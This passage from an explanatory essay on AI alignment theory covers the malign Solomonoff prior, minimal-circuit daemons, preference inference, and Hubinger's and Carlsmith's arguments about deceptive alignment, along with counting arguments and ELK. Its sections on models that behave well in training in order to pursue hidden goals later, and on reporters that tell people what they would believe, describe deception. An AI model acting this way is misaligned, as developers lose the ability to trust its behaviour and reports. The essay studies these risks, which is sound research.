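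Christiano replied that the agents can guess, and can use many possible channels at once. Suppose they send a sequence as pulses of light, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A machine that swaps the two frequencies outputs the opposite of the data and is ruled out immediately. Wrong guesses therefore reduce the agents' weight but do not reverse their message. The honest program also needs a reading rule, which is awkward because nobody designed the camera so that a short program could find its data. A civilization that wants outsiders to read its message can make it much easier to read.

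This answers the point about the tape, but Cohen also argued that the agents would face competition. Their advantage comes from concentrating on data that matter to decision-makers, and a short program might do that directly, without simulating a civilization that could later turn on its users. Cohen offered rough estimates of the cost of each approach:

| Requirement | Bits |
|---|---|
| Consequentialists evolve | 18 |
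| The program has not produced any output before they can act | 18 |
| They guess correctly how it reads their universe | 40 |
| They choose to imitate data that matter to decision-makers | 15 |
| They choose to deceive at the critical moment | 5 |
| **Total for the agents** | **96** |
| **A direct program with the same targets** | **30** |

After further discussion Cohen reduced the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves the agents 51 bits behind. The uncertainty is large, since his original range for that entry alone was 18 to 150 bits. Christiano thought a signal built by a civilization would almost certainly be easier to specify than the idea of an important decision. This part of the dispute rests on intuition because nobody has found a way to measure either quantity.

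### Whether computable agents can target an uncomputable prior

The writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so the simulated agents, who live in a computable universe, cannot calculate it or simulate anyone who does. At best they can study people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe before giving an answer is extremely slow. So although the agents could influence the true prior, they could foresee only the use of substitutes, which they could not influence.

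Simulating someone who uses even an approximate version of the prior also creates a regress, because the agents must simulate the programs in the prior, including the one that generates their own universe. The simulated copy of their universe always runs more slowly than the original, so they can never use it to find out what they will do next.

Defenders reply that the agents need only a good enough model. A chess program faces a similar regress, since each player's best move depends on the other's, and it handles this by modelling later moves crudely. Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class their opponents are using. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) addresses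 it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can consult it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the solution for the original problem.

The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. Leike and colleagues give the example of a machine that asks which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produces the other. The oracle has to answer with a fair coin flip, which gives the machine no information. So a consistent model of mutual prediction exists, but agents who tried to use it to change the predictions they were consulting might get only random answers. Nostalgebraist's objection shows that Christiano's argument needs a formal model in which the manipulation succeeds, though it does not refute the argument.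 Defenders of the argument have not supplied such a model.

### Whether the fault lies in this particular prior

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thinks the focus on Solomonoff induction is misleading. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she argues that the same problem threatens any system that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well about which civilizations arise in simple universes. She expects the problem to extend to neural networks and speed priors, because every powerful learner needs some preference for simplicity.

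The condition about observations matters because of what Kosoy calls bridge rules. A theory of physics cannot predict what a particular camera will record without an additional rule that connects the physical world to that camera. The full length of this rule counts toward the complexity of the honest hypothesis, but simulators can place the same observations where a much shorter rule can locate them.

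David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without Solomonoff induction. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only makes honest predictions. Its operators are deciding whether to fight some aliens or accept their demands, and they ask which choice their president will approve of in ten years. The Oracle calculates that such decisions are rare in reality but that a civilization could simulate millions of them with few resources, and it concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that most simulators would sympathize with the aliens and would reward surrender by making the simulated president approve of it. It therefore predicts that surrender will go better, and the real operators give in.

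Matolcsi argues that the operators' main mistake was asking for a probability, when they should have weighted each possibility by how much depended on it. Even if most copies of the decision are simulated, the real one may affect a large part of the universe, so someone who took the stakes into account would act almost entirely as if the situation were real. This is good advice for the decision-maker, but it doesn't change the Oracle's probabilities.

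A commenter on Xu's post doubted that the broader problem would matter in realistic cases, arguing that a learner which runs hypotheses much smarter than itself is wasting its computing power. Kosoy answered that the learner, like the Oracle, could reason about what such agents would do without running them. This makes the threat more general, but the conclusion then depends on the learner's ability to estimate the wishes of civilizations it has never observed.

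### A predictor outside the world it predicts

Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument for a different reason. He thought that if the universal prior weighs evidence correctly and still assigns the simulation hypothesis substantial probability, then people should take the hypothesis seriously too, and there is no attack to worry about. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains what he came to see as the flaw in this view.

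People know that anything that makes inferences about the universe is part of it, so they are not surprised that their data come from an inhabited planet. Solomonoff induction does not assume this. Its hypotheses are all computable programs and the predictor is uncomputable, so no hypothesis can describe a world that contains the predictor. The prior therefore allows for data from any source, even a dust cloud, and a hypothesis needs many bits to specify a sensor attached to a thinking machine. If the data come from a universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers, most of that information is already implied and needs few extra bits. The simulation hypothesis thus gains probability for explaining why the data go to a thinking machine, which the predictor should have been able to take as given.

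Embedded agency is the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Giving the agent a model of its own behaviour does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a variant of AIXI that has such a model but still treats itself as separate from its environment.

Wyeth also quotes a calculation by Wei Dai. If a civilization builds a trillion replicas of the predictor's planet, and pointing to any one replica takes about as many bits as pointing to the original, the replicas together have a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of 40 bits. Wyeth replies that the rival hypothesis must also specify when the simulators interfere. Every important moment that passes without interference counts against that hypothesis, and moments with short enough descriptions become rarer over time. The predictor should eventually learn that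 no one will interfere, though this could take many years.

Despite his change of mind, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. For the argument to work, the rival universe must be simple, produce intelligent life early enough that specifying the time takes few bits, and have spare computing power. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes, a concern that Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Any machine people could build would only approximate Solomonoff induction, and the argument may not apply to approximations.

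The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached a related conclusion in the discussion of Xu's post. With enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents can't distort its predictions for long without losing their weight. That guarantee fails if the world reacts to the predictions, because the world then depends on Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. Wentworth therefore expects that a good theory of embedded agency would also eliminate the malign agents. But a commenter pointed out that the agents could predict perfectly until one irreversible decision, after which losing their weight would no longer matter to them.

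Two lines of research try to supply parts of such a theory. Logical induction replaces the uncomputable mixture with a computable market of bets on mathematical statements, which lets a predictor have reasonable beliefs about its own calculations. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped to develop, replaces single probability distributions with sets of them. The learner prepares for the worst case in a set, so it does not need a complete hypothesis about the world. Kosoy says a version of infra-Bayesianism without bridge rules would remove the malign hypotheses' enormous advantage, though not the hypotheses themselves.

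### Whether penalizing computation helps

Simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation, so a natural remedy is to penalize running time, as the speed prior does. If the penalty were log₂ t bits for t steps, a universe that needed 10^100 steps to produce its first message would be penalized by about 332 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits that Xu's agents gain by choosing their targets. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers this remedy because it penalizes hypotheses in which a large outside world surrounds the Earth, but does not expect the speed prior itself to work.

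However, the honest program also simulates a universe from the beginning, so it incurs a similar penalty. The winner would probably be some fast approximation, which might contain its own learning process. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) considered the extreme case of a minimal circuit, the smallest network of logic gates that solves a given problem. He asked whether such a circuit could contain a daemon, a component that pursues its own aims. A daemon seems to waste gates, so removing it should leave a smaller circuit that still works. But if the daemon's workings are sufficiently disguised, no efficient procedure can find that smaller circuit, which rules out most of the obvious ways to prove that minimal circuits are safe.

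Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that minimal circuits are not always safe if two conditions hold. The first is that, for some natural set of tasks, the fastest solution is to run a learning process that searches for a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The second is that, on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, one that behaves well only to serve another goal. If both hold, some natural task has a deceptive minimal circuit. Xu explains that penalizing the whole program's running time need not make the policy inside it fast, because searching for a faster policy may take longer than using a slow one.

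Both of Hubinger's conditions are open to question. Search does not always take the least computation. A chess program, for example, can look up common endgames in a table instead of working them out. The argument also depends on the learning process sometimes producing deceptive policies, so it gives no reason to think that penalizing computation causes deception. If the conditions hold, though, the penalty might not prevent deception.

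## What simplicity selects when several explanations fit the same behaviour

Two accounts of an agent can predict exactly the same behaviour but differ on what the agent wants. More observations of that behaviour will never show which account is right, so any preference between them has to come from inductive bias. This problem arises in alignment when an AI system tries to learn what people want by watching them, and when researchers try to work out what goals a trained model has.

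### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer someone's aims from what they do. Most assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as planning badly or giving in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it does not know in advance how rational the person is.

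Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a planner-reward pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's biases and errors. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the learner knows π perfectly.

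Even then, the reward function could be anything. The proof is to define, for any reward function R, a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π.

A dieter eats salad at home, eats cake at every party and regrets it the next morning. Most people would say that the dieter wants to be healthy but is weak-willed around cake. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give four other accounts that predict the same meals. The last column shows what an AI assistant would do if it accepted each account and tried to maximize the corresponding reward.

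| Account | Planner | Reward | The assistant would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Pursues the reward, but lapses near cake | Positive for good health | Keep cake out of reach |
| Indifferent | Salad at home and cake at parties, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Have no reason to do anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the dieter in fact does, 0 for anything else | Keep things as they are, cake included |
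| Double negative | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the dieter in fact does, 0 for anything else | Get the dieter to do anything else |
| Sign-reversed | Works against the reward, but lapses near cake | Positive for poor health | Ruin the dieter's health |

The sign-reversed account negates both the planner and the reward function of the reasonable account. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, a person who wants to be healthy and competently pursues health eats the same food as a person who wants to be ill but competently avoids illness.

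The dieter's regrets do not show which account is correct, because saying "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is also behaviour, and all five accounts predict it. Treating the remark as sincere already assumes something about the planner.

### Why simplicity does not help

Learners usually escape this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure each pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K(p, R), the length of the shortest program that describes it. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra instruction of, say, a bits:

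K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

Conversely, anyone who has the behaviour can build the indifferent, greedy and double-negative pairs from it with another short instruction, of b bits:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b.

Each degenerate pair is therefore within a + b bits of the simplest pair that fits. Suppose the shortest description of the dieter's behaviour takes a million bits and each instruction takes 50. Then every pair that fits takes at least 999,950 bits, and the degenerate ones take at most 1,000,050. Reversing the signs of the reasonable pair also takes only a few bits, so the true reward function and its opposite are about equally complex.

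"About equally" can still allow a large difference in probability, because under the universal prior a gap of only 20 bits is a factor of a million. The inequalities show that the reasonable pair can be simpler than the degenerate pairs by only a small number of bits, a gap that the choice of programming language could easily produce. They do not prove that the prior favours a degenerate pair. For the degenerate pairs to be clearly more probable, the reasonable pair must be much more complex than the behaviour itself.

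Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to reflect someone's judgement of what counts as a mistake, and these judgements vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts, and people who disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because on the indifferent and greedy accounts the dieter never makes a mistake.

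This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. The complexity of the reasonable pair proves little, because human behaviour is complex too. If the brain really does apply something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain the reasonable pair, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. The same reasoning also seems to count against using simplicity in physics. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is imperfect, because a physicist mainly needs correct predictions, including predictions of experiments, and can get them however a theory divides laws from starting conditions. An assistant that predicts the dieter perfectly still needs the division into planner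 and reward before it can help. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign-reversed pair is still nearly as simple as the reasonable one.

Penalizing running time does not help either. The indifferent pair runs as fast as the behaviour itself. The greedy pair is slower if its planner checks every available action against what the dieter would do. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner with access to the reward function's code can detect that the function only makes this comparison, and then compute the dieter's action just once. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward separately also fails, since each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

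### How costly a wrong guess can be

Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the chosen policy earns. If we assume nothing about the planner, then for any policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the maximum possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

The worst-case regret is at least half the maximum because the correct reward function could be either R or its negative, −R. Suppose the best policy earns 100 under R and the worst earns −100, so the largest possible regret is 200. An assistant whose policy earns 0 has a regret of 100 whether R or −R is correct. If its policy does better under R, it does worse under −R by the same amount, so the two regrets always add up to 200 and at least one of them must be 100 or more. This argument covers only the worst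 case and doesn't show how likely it is.

### What would have to be added

The simplicity results are semi-formal. They assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Simplicity always depends on the choice of reference machine, so someone who already knew the true pair could design a language that encodes it as a single 0 and gives every other pair an extremely long encoding.

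People often agree in their judgements of one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI system would need some of them built in. One might be that people's regrets are usually evidence of error.

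Their results use only behaviour, so evidence about how the brain computes might seem to help in choosing between the explanations. Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge, which predicts what an agent will do in any circumstances, from white-box knowledge of its internal workings. The 2017 paper gives an example of the difference. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She reaches the same decision by a different procedure in each case, so someone who could read her "code" could tell which she wanted.

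The code is informative only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and brains have no labels. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on the brain, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that reads beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. That answer seems too pessimistic, because the cruder degenerate pairs become hard to defend if planner and reward have to correspond to real parts of the brain. But this requirement is an extra assumption, and the hardest question remains whether an assistant ought to serve the dieter's craving for cake or the resolution to lose weight, which a scan can't settle because the brain contains both.

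### Hubinger's argument that simplicity favours deception

Developers who judge a model by its behaviour in training face the same ambiguity. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that a bias towards simplicity makes this the default. He supposes that training is demanding enough that only a model which fully understands what its developers want can do well. Three kinds of model then perform perfectly:

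- An internally aligned model has the developers' objective written into it as its own.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever its picture of the world identifies as the developers' objective. Hubinger calls this a pointer.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and cooperates so that it can pursue the goal later.

Hubinger treats a model's length as a sum:

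length = world model + search procedure + objective.

Hubinger takes the first two terms to be equal, because all three models need to understand the same world and solve the same tasks. The models then differ only in their objectives. An internally aligned model must encode the full complexity of what the developers want. A corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every case, which he thinks is harder than it sounds. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a short pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a human hatched the egg. A deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. Its description doesn't get longer as the developers' objective becomes more complicated, so at some point it should be the shortest of the three.

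How much this matters depends on how much simpler the deceptive model is, and Hubinger says he does not know whether the difference is 10 bits or 10,000. If training weighted models as the universal prior weights programs, a 10-bit difference would make deception about a thousand times as likely as the alternative, which a modest change in training might reverse. Reversing a 10,000-bit difference would take a different way of training. Hubinger reaches the same conclusion without appealing to simplicity, by assuming that the result depends on the path training takes. On that assumption, extending a model's early, rough goals into long-term ones may be a smaller step than building a correct pointer.

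A bias towards speed favours the aligned model, which can start on the task directly, while the deceptive model has to work out each time it runs that serving the developers now will bring it more gold coins later. Hubinger nevertheless expects developers to move away from speed, because models selected for it would generalize worse. His evidence is double descent. In an experiment with translation models of increasing size, errors on new data were worst at about the size where the model was just large enough to fit its training data, then fell again as size increased. Choosing the smallest model that fits would therefore have meant choosing the worst one. The evidence is less clear than he suggests, because a network with few parameters is both quick to run and short to write down, so the same curve could also count against simplicity.

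### Whether the deceptive model is really shorter

A commenter on Hubinger's talk objected that a deceptive model also needs to know the developers' objective. To imitate that objective, it must represent it in full in its world model and be able to refer to it when planning. An aligned model could use the same representation and reference. The aligned model's goal would then be a pointer to "what the developers want", the deceptive model's would be a pointer to something like "gold coins", and nothing obvious makes the first much longer. Hubinger's reply to a similar question, that a deceptive model can work out what the developers want as it runs without storing it in its weights, could also apply to an aligned model.

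In *Simplicity arguments* (2023), Joe Carlsmith tries to quantify the difference. He prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by how many of a network's parameters it uses, since this avoids choosing a programming language. Suppose that at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most about a million parameters, so leaving one out saves at most a millionth of the model. But a deceptive model needs the concept anyway, so it saves only on the pointer to the concept it has as a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, pointers to them need at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest deceptive goal saves at most about 50 parameters in a trillion.

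Whether this is negligible depends on how training treats simplicity. If training weighted models by 2^−n, where n is description length in bits, the full 50 bits would favour the deceptive model by a factor of about 10^15, and deception would be close to certain. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other work, saving even 50 parameters in a trillion should make almost no difference. Carlsmith finds the second explanation more compelling and does not assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. Mingard and colleagues found their exponential relation in untrained networks, and nobody knows whether anything like it applies to the goals of a large trained model.

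Carlsmith also points out that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, it should produce models with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He doubts this, and most accounts of deception give the model a goal related to its training. But if relevance to training makes a goal easier to adopt, the developers' own objective should be easier to adopt too. Overall, he thinks deceptive models probably do have simpler goals, though the difference may be very small.

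### Counting goals

A related argument counts possible goals instead of comparing their simplicity. A great many goals would give a model reason to behave well in training, and only a few are the ones developers intend, so training will probably produce an unintended one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible ones. Almost every function that fits those examples gets nearly all the other sums wrong, so by counting, the network should have failed on new sums, but it did not. Networks can represent such bad functions, so an inability to do so does not explain the result. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded errors on held-out data and produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where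 guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training found a nearby network that scored 98.5%.

The parody defeats any count that treats all functions as equally likely, but not one weighted by simplicity. A commenter explained that more models meet a short specification, because it leaves many bits free and each setting of those bits is another model. Addition wins easily under this count because it has a short program.

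Belrose and Pope have a second parody, this time of simplicity itself. A network could give the same answer to every sum outside its training data, which seems simpler than adding. It is not simpler by program length, because the program would have to record which 992 sums were in the training data, and that takes well over ten thousand bits for a random selection. Their better point is that "simple" means little until someone specifies which measure training follows. They think the known biases of networks make deception less likely. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, but a deceptive model must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. They put the chance that deception arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Hubinger's offhand estimate was about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in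 complex environments.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces such disagreements to the choice of what to count. Its example is Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if a point along a radius is, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is. A critic replied that goals friendly to humans would have a tiny share under almost any weighting not rigged in their favour. The post's author answered that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The selection process can therefore overwhelm a starting point based on counting.

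Experiments on that process are more informative, though the clearest one in this debate involves a very limited agent. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned a simple goal that fitted the data, which was to go right, and it ignored the coin when they moved it. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to produce the intended goal. This suggests that slightly more varied data can correct ordinary mistakes about goals, but it does not test Hubinger's case, because the agent could not reason about its own training. A model capable of that reasoning would collect the coin wherever it was, whatever its long-term goal.

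### Answers that people would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined a similar choice in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Developers train an additional component, the reporter, on people's own answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the translator, translates the system's internal state into an answer. Another, the imitator, works out what a person watching the camera would believe. The two agree throughout training if nothing fools the people who supply the answers, but if a thief later puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, only the translator will report the theft. A penalty on complexity was meant to exclude the imitator because it needs a model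 of how people reason, and a penalty on computation was meant to exclude it because running that model takes time. But if the system represents the world in concepts very unlike human ones, translating them may take more code or more computation than imitating a person, and the penalties would then favour the imitator.
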